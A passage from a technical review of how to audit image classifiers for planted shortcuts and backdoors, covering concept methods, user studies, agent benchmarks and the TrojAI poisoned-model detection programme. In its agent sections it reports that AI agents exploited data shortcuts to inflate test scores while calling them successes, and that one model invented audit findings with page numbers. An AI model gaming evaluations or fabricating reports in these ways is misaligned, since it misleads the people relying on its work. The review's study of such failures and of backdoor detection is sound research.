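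Pahde and colleagues also retrained the networks with a penalty for using the timestamp's direction. In VGG-16, the share of heatmap importance on the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 percent when they computed the direction as the difference of averages, but only to 55 percent when they used the weights of a support vector machine, the usual kind of probe for CAVs. In the other two networks, neither direction changed this share by more than three points, so a more accurate direction does not guarantee a better repair.

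The difference of averages also does not solve the hospital problem. If most images with a timestamp show melanomas, the difference mixes the timestamp with the melanoma.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) address correlated concepts in *ICON decomposition*, published in August 2026. They argue that testing one concept at a time causes the false alarms, and they analyse all the concepts together with the outcome, here the diagnosis. Their method, ICON, divides up the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much the activations differ between images:

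1. Make a table with a row for each audit image and a column for each concept and the outcome. Make a second table with the layer's activations, and put all columns in both tables on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the concept columns and the weighted sum of the activation columns that have the largest covariance. Subtract what they account for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
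3. For each pair, predict the weighted sum of activations from the concepts, adding one concept at a time and starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond those already added.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. These shares and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

The order in step 3 matters a great deal. Suppose a clean model's melanoma score has a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis, and the diagnosis has a correlation of 0.94 with a microscope artifact in the audit images. Even if the model ignores the artifact, its score has a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.752 with it, so the artifact on its own seems to explain 0.752², or 57 percent, of the variance in the score. If the diagnosis comes first, it explains 64 percent and the artifact adds nothing, but if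 the artifact comes first, it explains 57 percent and the diagnosis adds only 7.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that putting the largest weight first is a convention, because data alone cannot determine how to assign the shared variance. They chose it to reduce false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut that is slightly weaker than the diagnosis and strongly correlated with it.

### The microscope and the timestamp

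Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ISIC 2019. They removed 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained a VGG-16 network at each of the ten levels. The audit covered nine diagnostic classes and nine artifacts, seven of which occurred naturally, such as rulers and band-aids.

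To check reliance on the artifact, they compared each network's accuracy on clean test images with its accuracy on test images that had the same dose of the artifact as its training images. Accuracy was higher with the artifact, and the difference rose from 0.2 percentage points at a dose of 10 percent to 7.0 at 90 percent. Only the melanoma images differed between the two test sets, and the nine classes were weighted equally, so a 7-point difference overall means a 63-point difference on melanomas. At a dose of 40 percent, the difference was about 1.3 points overall, or 12 points on melanomas.

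They then audited all ten networks with the same test images, in which 10 percent of the melanomas had the artifact. At the output layer, the artifact's share of the importance that ICON assigned to the listed concepts and classes rose from about 0 percent for the clean network to 43 percent at the highest dose. The early layers of both the clean network and the 40 percent network encoded the artifact, as expected for something visible in the images, so an auditor who examined only an early layer could not have told the two networks apart. The clean network filtered out the artifact in later layers, while the 40 percent network retained it through to the output.

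To check for false alarms, the researchers audited the clean network with nine sets of images in which the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the artifact stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers for all nine sets. The linear probe's score grew with the correlation and reached 12 percent, although the network's training images did not contain the artifact. TCAV scores stayed high, whether computed with probe weights or with the difference of averages.

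To test a correlation between two artifacts, the researchers took the network trained at a microscope dose of 40 percent and added timestamps to a growing share of the audit images that showed the microscope. No network had trained on timestamps. ICON again gave the timestamps less than 1 percent, while the probe's score followed the correlation. TCAV gave them about 9 percent when it used the difference of averages, but with probe weights its result varied between 0.5 and 11 percent from one set of audit images to the next.

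These are convincing tests of false alarms, but Rane and colleagues measured ICON's sensitivity on images where the artifact and melanoma were only weakly correlated (0.30). They do not report its score for a network that relied on the artifact when the correlation was 0.94. ICON might have attributed most of that network's predictions to the diagnosis, and a method that always did so would also have passed the false-alarm test.

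Their simulation fills part of this gap, because some of its networks relied on features that were correlated with the outcome. They generated simple images from known causes, trained 90 networks, and compared each method's division of importance with the true one. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. In the two inner layers examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the researchers note, the test favours ICON over probes and TCAV because the true importance was defined as a share of variance.

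### What the unexplained variance means

ICON also reports how much of a layer's variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder could mean that the list lacks a shortcut. That warning would be useful in a case like Adebayo and colleagues', where the clinical concepts revealed nothing. A large remainder could also mean that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. Rane and colleagues cannot yet tell these two explanations apart, and the remainder does not show which concept is missing.

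In the skin networks, the unexplained share of variance was about 80 percent or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55 percent for the clean network and 42 percent for the network trained with the planted artifact at a dose of 40 percent. The clean network's share was higher, probably because the artifact was on the concept list and explained part of the other network's output. A high share is normal for these networks and doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

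Removing the microscope from the list would test whether the unexplained share rises when a shortcut is missing. It might rise only a little, because the diagnosis is always on the list and would account for the part of the shortcut correlated with it.

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to data without planted signals. A network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0 percent accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, close to chance. In a second network, which predicted age, a probe ranked employment status and sex highly, but ICON attributed almost none of the output to either. Removing the link between sex and age from the test data did not noticeably change the network's errors. They could not run this check for employment status because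 some age groups had too few people in some employment categories.

### Positive controls for clinical features

Artificial lenses and timestamps are easy to insert, but doctors want to know whether a classifier uses the features they look for themselves. Rahman, Islam and colleagues examined this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026). Their positive controls are classifiers trained to detect one clinical feature, which an audit should then identify.

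The researchers' own audit uses a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise and seven numbers, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. The researchers raise one number from 0 to 1, keep the noise and the other six numbers fixed, and measure how the classifier's score changes from the first image to the second. This is called a counterfactual audit because it compares an image with a version that differs, ideally, in only one feature.

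The generator did not achieve this ideal. Raising the "pigmentation" input increased a separate model's reading of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but increased its reading of another feature, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Only four of the seven inputs affected their own feature more than the other inputs did.

The first controls failed because of how the researchers chose the training images. They used a model to score every image for the veil, then trained a classifier to distinguish the top quarter from the bottom quarter. Only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more, so most of the top quarter had no real veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score but by 1.22 in the score for visible blood vessels. The classifier had learned mostly other features, and the audit reported blood vessels and pigmentation. The audit therefore failed under a rule the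 researchers had fixed beforehand, although its answer was probably closer to the truth than the intended answer, the veil.

TCAV passed this faulty control. Its examples of the veil came from the same scores as the classifier's labels, so they contained the same unintended differences.

To fix the design, the researchers paired each image that scored high on a feature with a low-scoring image that had the same melanoma label and was as similar as possible on the other six features. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen feature and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four classifiers for each of four features: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation, and regression structures, which are scar-like areas where a lesion has faded. They left out the veil because the generator could not control it well enough. Matching fixed how the controls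 were built, but nobody has shown that the audit can detect a classifier that uses the veil.

| Method | Matched controls passed | With labels from a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| TCAV, standard software | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Regression on feature scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

The second set of labels was needed because the same model had labelled both the first controls and the generator's training images, so both could have shared its mistakes. Regression structures had too few pairs for this second test. The two labelling models are not fully independent, because both learned from the same expert-labelled images. The four classifiers for each feature also share their training pairs, so the results are closer to four and three independent successes than to 16 and 12.

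TCAV failed on all four vision transformers, a type of network without convolutions, and on one ResNet-50. Part of the reason is that only averaging and a linear step follow the last layers of a ResNet-50, so the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the standard software, 95.8 percent of the scores took one of these values. Rahman and colleagues used probe weights as their vectors and note that the vectors Pahde and colleagues used may behave differently. The methods also had different pass rules, so the table is not a precise ranking.

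Simple regression predicts a classifier's output from the feature scores of real images. It succeeded on the controls, but they do little to test its main weakness, correlated features, because matching removes most of the correlation. On the actual melanoma classifiers, where features occur together, regression ranked blood vessels highest, while the counterfactual audit found larger effects for pigmentation.

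### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Such a classifier has learned nothing about melanoma, so an audit should not find that it relies on a clinical feature. Yet 13 percent of the tests on these classifiers found a positive, statistically significant effect. Under the rule for positive controls, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

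This can happen because each test measured whether one fixed classifier responded consistently to dozens of generated image sequences. Almost any function of an image responds consistently when the image gets darker, even if the response is tiny and unrelated to the task. More image sequences provide stronger evidence that the response exists, but not that training on melanoma produced it, which can only be established by comparing classifiers.

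When the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs, the first shuffled-label classifier's largest effect was 0.47 times the typical value for melanoma classifiers, above the limit of 0.25. Before this adjustment, the ratio was 0.023, which had seemed to show that the audit was safe. But the classifier's outputs varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers.

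The researchers therefore used a standardised margin, which is the effect of the target feature minus the largest other effect, divided by the standard deviation of the outputs. The margin was higher in all eight pigment-network controls, all eight blood-vessel controls and seven of eight pigmentation controls than in any shuffled-label classifier. It was close to zero in the regression-structure controls, although they had passed the original rule. The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new classifiers.

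The comparison also supports one finding about real melanoma classifiers, that their scores depend on pigmentation. Raising the pigmentation input changed their scores by 1.01 standard deviations on average, while the scores of 95 percent of the shuffled-label classifiers changed by less than 0.88. This gap is much narrower than the significance tests on individual classifiers suggested.

### Choosing controls for a concept audit

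A planted signal tests only an audit's sensitivity. Measuring false alarms requires at least two other kinds of model. The first is a clean model, audited with images in which the signal and the class occur together. This tests whether the audit mistakes correlations in its own images for the model's behaviour, as the linear probe did in the microscope experiment. The second is a model trained on shuffled labels, which shows how large an effect can arise without learning the task. One such model is not enough. Even with 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, which is still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

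The sensitivity test should also use strongly correlated audit images, since an audit can avoid false alarms by attributing everything to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues' networks would be suitable, with the 90 percent network as the positive control and the clean network as the negative control on the same images.

Rahman and colleagues object that planted marks do not show whether a method can find the clinical structures a classifier uses. They are right about sensitivity. A timestamp has sharp edges and is either present or absent, whereas an irregular pigment network varies by degrees and tends to occur with other signs of melanoma. A method could therefore find every timestamp and still confuse pigmentation with a veil. But if a method misses a conspicuous mark that the model clearly relies on, there is little reason to trust it with subtler features, which are harder to find.

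Matched controls are more realistic, but their right answers are less certain. Researchers know which labels a control learned from, but not which features it uses to predict them. It may use something that none of the seven scores measures. Researchers can compare the same photograph with and without a timestamp, but they have no such pair for a real lesion, and the generated substitutes changed several features at once.

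## What people and AI agents find when they look for the signal

A heatmap or concept score is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion about the model. Two user studies tested whether people did so for models with faults the researchers had planted. Later experiments gave AI agents comparable tasks, though several used tables or documents instead of images.

### Dogs on ten backgrounds

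*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes a 2020 user study with 54 participants from a university mailing list. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a heatmap, and answered "do you think this specific model is ready to be sold to customers?" on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also chose a reason from a list of four or wrote their own.

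The researchers prepared five conditions with a classifier for ten dog breeds. In one, the model was normal. In another, it had trained on images in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas, so this study marked all ten classes instead of one. The other three conditions were a model trained on random labels, a model with a scrambled last layer, and a normal model that had to classify breeds it had never seen. The heatmaps were gradient maps, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

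| Heatmap | Normal model, median (mean) | Background model, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model with gradient maps and SmoothGrad, but rated the background model slightly higher on average with integrated gradients. Their ratings of the background model varied widely, and some people recommended selling it. They were much more certain about the model trained on random labels, whose median ratings were 1 or 2.

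In the other faulty conditions, participants relied mostly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong. The test images for the background model had the same backgrounds as its training images, so its predictions probably looked correct. That left the heatmaps and the photographs as evidence of a fault. For each type of heatmap, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many of them did not consider this a sufficient reason to reject the model.

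Their uncertainty may have been partly reasonable. The researchers measured how well heatmaps marked the background on a separate network for birds and dogs. The three types of heatmap had a similarity of 0.62 to 0.70 to an ideal map, though Zhou and colleagues dispute that ideal. The researchers report no such scores for the dog-breed model. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed to the ratings. People might have become suspicious just from seeing a row of beagles in canyons.

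### Warning some participants about the signal

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only predictions. They also randomly split their 200 participants into two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Participants again rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores and influence rankings of training images.

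The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the explanations, and that those who had been warned rejected it only with TCAV. But with TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both the spurious and the normal model. The warning seems to have made people more cautious in general rather than better at telling the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a small improvement.

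Without a warning, participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while those with only predictions gave both a 4. Influence rankings did not help, since participants who had them gave both models a 3 whether or not they had been warned. The ratings of the spurious model alone don't show this difference, because the SmoothGrad and influence groups both gave it a 3.

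### What a recommendation leaves out

The scale measures willingness to release a model. Someone who chooses 3 may suspect a planted signal, find the heatmaps confusing, or want more test results, and someone who chooses 2 may be blaming the wrong feature. Doubt about a model doesn't show that the user has found the fault, and a developer who hears only that testers have doubts doesn't know what to fix.

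The reasons that participants gave in 2020 are somewhat better evidence of whether people find the signal. But "The heatmap did not highlight what I expected" leaves out what the heatmap highlighted instead. To measure whether people find the signal, researchers could ask them to name it or point to it. They would also need to count how often people name a similar fault in the normal model.

Another option is to test whether people can predict the model's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate, which suggests that a bad explanation can do more harm than none. A test for a planted signal would need new images in which the signal conflicts with the rest of the image. For example, someone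 who understood that a bone-age model relies on a hospital tag would predict "pre-puberty" for a tagged adult hand. On ordinary images the tag and the bones agree, so a participant could predict the model's answer without noticing the tag.

### Agents that build models

An AI agent may encounter a planted signal while inspecting a dataset, in which case it should report the signal, or while building a model, in which case it may exploit it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build models, using tables of numbers rather than images. Each agent received a training set and a public test set, and tried to get the best score on the public test set. The researchers then measured the score on a held-out set that the agent never saw. The training data and public test set contained a shortcut that the held-out set did not, much as the planted pixel was in the validation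 airplanes but not in the clean test set.

The shortcuts themselves are different from a mark on one class:

- In the entity-overlap task, rows come in groups, such as several records from one user. Each group has an offset that nobody could predict from the features. The same groups appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can look the offset up.
- In the near-duplicate task, each public test row has near copies in the training set with exactly the same target value.
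- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips. An agent can get consistently above 50 percent only by fitting its solution to the public test labels.

The shortcut in the entity-overlap task can reduce a model's typical error by about a third. About 40 percent of the target's variance comes from the features, 40 percent from the group offset and 20 percent from noise. If the total variance is 1, a model that uses only the features has an error variance of at least 0.6, or a typical error of 0.77. Averaging the four training rows from the same group removes nearly all the error except noise. The error variance is then 0.2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25, or a typical error of 0.50. The shortcut doesn't work on the held-out set because it contains only new groups, which have no training rows to average.

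Seven agents completed about 180 runs each. Two language models used the code, the logs and both scores to judge whether each run's final solution exploited the shortcut. They agreed on 93.6 percent of runs and, on average, found that 57.1 percent exploited it. The rate was 82.5 percent for entity overlap, 72.5 percent for near duplicates and 16.3 percent for the no-signal task. By agent, it ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in many of its runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these models have successors, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

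Half the runs included instructions not to rely on leaks, duplicates or similar shortcuts and to report any that the agent suspected. The rate was 54.0 percent in these runs and 60.2 percent in the others.

### Exploiting, noticing and reporting

An agent exploits a shortcut when its submitted solution depends on the shortcut. It notices the shortcut when it writes down what the pattern is, and it reports the shortcut when it tells the user that the pattern makes the score misleading. An agent can do any of these without the others.

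Prasad and colleagues examined the agents' own descriptions of their work in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as exploiting the shortcut:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 42.7% |
| Called the method invalid or questionable | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general concerns about overfitting | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
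| Wrote nothing usable | 0.9% |

In the largest group, the agent found the fault that a dataset audit should find and described it as an achievement. A user could still learn about the fault by reading the summary carefully, but would miss it by looking only for warnings.

The instruction to avoid shortcuts changed how agents described the shortcut more than it changed their solutions. Among matched pairs of runs in which agents submitted a solution that used the shortcut in both conditions, the share of runs in which the agent called the shortcut invalid or questionable rose from 9.7 percent without the instruction to 26.5 percent with it.

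The researchers did not analyse the descriptions from runs that did not use the shortcut. Some of those agents may have noticed and rejected it, while others may never have seen it. The share of runs that exploit a shortcut therefore doesn't measure how well agents would detect it in an audit.

### Agents that search for faults

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three text defects in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the defects in 60 of these papers.

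| Papers per request | Defects found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 of 9 |
| 7 | 15 of 21 |
| 8 | 4 of 144 |

In the requests with eight papers, the model reported phrases that appeared in none of them, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers and the supposed original wording for each. The invented phrases resembled the absurd ones the researchers had planted, so a reader could not have identified them as false by their style.

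Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the batch, but going from seven papers to eight is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Another possible cause, which they acknowledge, is that the model never read many of the papers, because it received web addresses instead of the text and had to fetch each paper itself. Either way, it returned confident findings instead of reporting that it could not do the task.

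The experiment shows that false alarms occur, but not how often they would on sound documents, because every paper contained planted defects. A reported defect that was not planted may still be real. For one paper, the model reported six defects, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were errors by the paper's authors. The researchers recommend searching the document for every phrase the model reports. An image audit could similarly count how often a reported mark occurs in each class.

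Agents also miss many faults that nobody planted. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) collects 221 cases from eight dataset platforms in which users or maintainers had reported problems such as wrong values, corrupted data and inaccurate documentation. The best agent found about 30 percent of the problems without hints and 78 percent with the most specific hint, which named the files involved and gave part of the context. Much of the difficulty was evidently knowing where to look, although that hint also gives away part of the answer.

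However, *DCA-Bench* does not test for shortcuts. Its closest category is data leakage, which has two cases, and none of its 18 tags describes a feature associated with one class. An agent can also succeed on a case while listing other problems that do not exist, so an agent's success rate is a poor measure of its false alarms.

### Agents that inspect image models

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on models that classify images. The agent proposes an attribute that the model might rely on, then generates or edits images to test this. Once it reaches a conclusion, it creates new images that should get high or low scores if the conclusion is right. If the model's scores don't match, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

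The researchers built 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the bird is not on a beach. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. The dependence is therefore certain, but the models did not learn it from altered images. When the dependence was strong, a language model judged the agent's description closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods in about 60 percent of comparisons.

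The agent did less well with dependences that are rare in real data, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model's priors limit which ideas the agent tests. This could be a serious weakness with a planted signal, since few people or models would test the blue value of one particular pixel. The benchmark also lacks negative controls. Every model in it depends on some attribute, so it can't show whether an agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

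*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method for finding unexpected associations in vision-language models. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the caption mentions. The method uses the resulting table of image contents to find what the model under examination associates with a given query. Users don't need to list suspected associations in advance, but the method can find only those involving things the captions mention.

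### Describing how two image sets differ

Captions can also help to examine the images themselves. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced VisDiff, which takes two sets of images and describes in words what is more common in the first:

1. Draw 20 images from each set at random and have a model write a caption for each.
2. Give the captions to a language model and ask for descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. Repeat this with other random samples and pool the answers.
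3. Use CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well every image in both sets matches each description.
4. Rank the descriptions by how well their scores separate the two sets, and discard those whose difference is not statistically significant.

VisDiff was tested on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, its top description scored 61 percent and the best of its top five scored 80 percent, with half credit for partial matches. The models it used date from 2023, so newer ones would probably do better. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced VisDiff's captions of individual images with a structured summary of each set, and got better results in five of six comparisons on VisDiff's test pairs.

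Dunlap and colleagues also mixed the sets to make the differences less clear. When each set contained 70 percent of its own images and 30 percent of the other's, the top description scored 49 percent, compared with 63 percent for unmixed sets in the same experiment. When the sets were mixed equally, the score fell to nearly zero, as expected for sets with no systematic difference.

This last case doesn't count false alarms, although it resembles a negative control. The score only measures whether VisDiff reports the original difference, so it would also be zero if VisDiff reported a different one that did not exist. The significance test removes most such descriptions, but at the usual threshold of 0.05, which VisDiff uses, one or two of 30 candidates would pass by chance.

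To find a signal in one class, an auditor would also need a suitable second set. Comparing marked airplanes with the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 would mainly produce the answer "airplanes", so it would be better to compare them with airplanes from another source. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the same class in ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to match the original. They found, for example, that the dining table images in ImageNetV2 more often showed people posing for a picture. But nobody had planted these differences, so there is no way to know how many VisDiff missed.

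Rare signals are also easy to miss. At a dose of 2 percent, three random samples of 20 images would together contain no marked image about 30 percent of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Even if one did appear, the language model would probably not propose a difference between the sets based on one unusual caption among 20. Yet in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a dose of 2 percent or less was enough to affect a classifier. A caption might mention a hospital tag, but it would almost certainly omit a single altered pixel or a slight blur.

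None of these studies plants a signal in one class of an image dataset and asks a vision-language model or an agent to find it. Such a test could use three copies of a dataset: one with a tag on a single class, one with the tag spread evenly over all classes, and one without tags. The agent would get the same open-ended question for each copy, and would succeed on the first only if it named both the tag and the class. On the second, it could correctly mention the tag but should not link it to a class. A person would need to check any other faults it reported, since they might be real.

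## Telling from the model alone whether its training data was altered

People who download a trained classifier often have no access to the images it learned from. They can still test the model, inspect its weights and compute explanations of its predictions, and they may hope to tell from these whether someone altered the training data. Researchers measure how well this works on a large collection of models:

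1. Train many models on altered data and many on clean data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Use some models from both groups, with labels, to build a detector.
3. Run the detector on the remaining models without revealing which are which, and count how often it is right.

One altered and one clean model are not enough to build a detector, because networks trained on the same images from different starting weights also produce different explanations. A detector built from a single pair could learn to tell those two networks apart and classify all their heatmaps correctly, then fail on a third. Exposing this problem requires testing the detector on models that were not used to build it, not just on new images.

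### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used this design to respond to Adebayo and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion about using explanations to find unknown signals. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, even if people can't see it.

The models named the shapes in two sets of computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signal in the marked class was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each signal, 100 trained models relied on it and 100 did not. A second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models in each group to predict, from a single explanation, which group a model came from. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, so guessing gives 0.5.

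The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were ideal, its average loss in bits would be 1 − *D*, where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' explanations. *D* is 0 when the groups produce the same explanations equally often and 1 when they have none in common. Real classifiers were not ideal and their loss was hard to estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

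Researchers compared heatmaps from integrated gradients, influence rankings of training images, and a concept method that reads properties such as shape from a model's activations.

| Pictures | Signal | Heatmaps | Influence rankings | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
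| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about the altered data. The most informative kind depended on the pictures.

The heatmap scores for 3dshapes are suspiciously good. They stayed at 0.98 or higher even for unmarked pictures from unmarked classes, where a heatmap has no signal to highlight. When Cardozo and colleagues simulated ideal heatmaps, the score for such pictures was 0.49, as expected, so the real heatmaps must have differed in some other way. The researchers suggest that learning a shortcut can change how a model processes unrelated classes. Training on altered pictures may also leave traces unrelated to the shortcut. Training a third group of models with the same signal spread evenly over all classes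 would help to distinguish these explanations.

The simulation also revealed a weakness in the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. On the measure for known signals, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. A high similarity is therefore hard to interpret without a random heatmap for comparison.

A real auditor could not use the second classifier, because it learned from 140 labelled models, half of them trained with the same signal as the altered models in the test. Anyone who could assemble those models would already know the signal. The scores show that models contain information about whether their training data was altered, but not that anyone could extract it without knowing the signal. A harder test would train the classifier on models trained with squares and stripes, then test it on models trained with noise.

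### NIST's collections of poisoned classifiers

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gave auditors a more varied set of models through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's testers trained 19,264 models for images, text and other tasks, about half of them with a hidden trigger. NIST ran the tests in rounds, each with its own collection of models.

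The first round's training collection, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, consists of 1,000 classifiers that sort artificial traffic signs into five classes with more than 99 percent accuracy. In half of them, a coloured polygon on the sign triggers a wrong answer. The polygon's colour, shape and size vary between models, so a detector cannot rely on learning one trigger. For each model, the auditor receives the model file, example images of each class, and a label showing whether the model is poisoned. Because of a software bug, four models labelled as poisoned have no trigger.

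Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran offline on withheld models. A detector had to output the probability that each model was poisoned. At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the same −log *p* used as a loss in training. This penalises confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities. The programme later switched to AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones.

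Most teams used one of two approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and poisoned models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that moves many images to the same wrong class. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion is arguably more successful, especially for larger models, though it takes much more computation.

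The latest image-classification round for detectors was in September 2022 and had 216 withheld models. A 2024 round asked teams to remove triggers instead. Reese and colleagues analyzed 96 detectors from six teams in the 2022 round and found an average AUC of 0.924. The best team's detectors averaged 0.959. The analysis left out detectors with an AUC below about 0.85, so these averages describe only successful submissions.

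A detector with a good AUC on a collection where half the models are poisoned can still raise mostly false alarms when poisoned models are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If ten models in 1,000 are poisoned, it flags nine of them along with 99 clean models, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round, and some did well on the second, but none did well on the fourth. The team's later detectors transferred better. According to NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, the scores measure a detector's performance only on the collection tested.

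### How the triggers differ from a class-wide signal

The TrojAI triggers are backdoors with changed labels, so the results apply only partly to a signal planted in every image of one class. In the first round, altered images made up roughly 10 or 50 percent of the target class. The models therefore saw many clean images of every class and recognised them well.

A model trained on images with a pixel planted on every airplane may fail on airplanes without it, so an auditor with clean example images, as in TrojAI, could often test the model on them instead of using a detector. Detection is harder when the example images also carry the signal.

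Some TrojAI triggers also worked only on images from one original class. To teach a model this restriction, the testers put the same polygon on images from other classes but kept those images' true labels. The polygon alone therefore did not predict the target class, whereas the altered pixel in the airplane experiment does.

Trigger inversion should still work for some class-wide signals, because adding the pixel to an image of a frog also moves the prediction to "airplane". A search limited to small patches would miss a blurred background, but larger triggers were not always harder to detect. In the 2022 round, some triggers were colour filters over the whole image, and detectors were more than 20 percent less accurate on poisoned models without such a filter.

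False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors sometimes mistook ordinary classification errors for triggers, and most of the good detectors wrongly flagged some of the same clean models. To find out why, the testers searched the 2022 models for small patches that would cause consistent errors. They found such patches in clean models too, but these worked less reliably than planted triggers. In poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the trigger. Of the highly effective patches for classes with a planted trigger, 73 percent produced the same wrong answer as that trigger.

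"Clean" in these collections means that nobody planted a trigger. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural" trojans for exploitable shortcuts that models learn on their own. An alarm about a model with such a shortcut counts as false in TrojAI, but it could be useful to someone looking for shortcuts.

To reduce the need for labelled collections of models, the programme also supplied only one clean and one poisoned model in some later rounds. One of the more successful methods in this setting trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and compared their weights with the original's. Larger differences suggested that the original was poisoned.

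### Identifying the marked class

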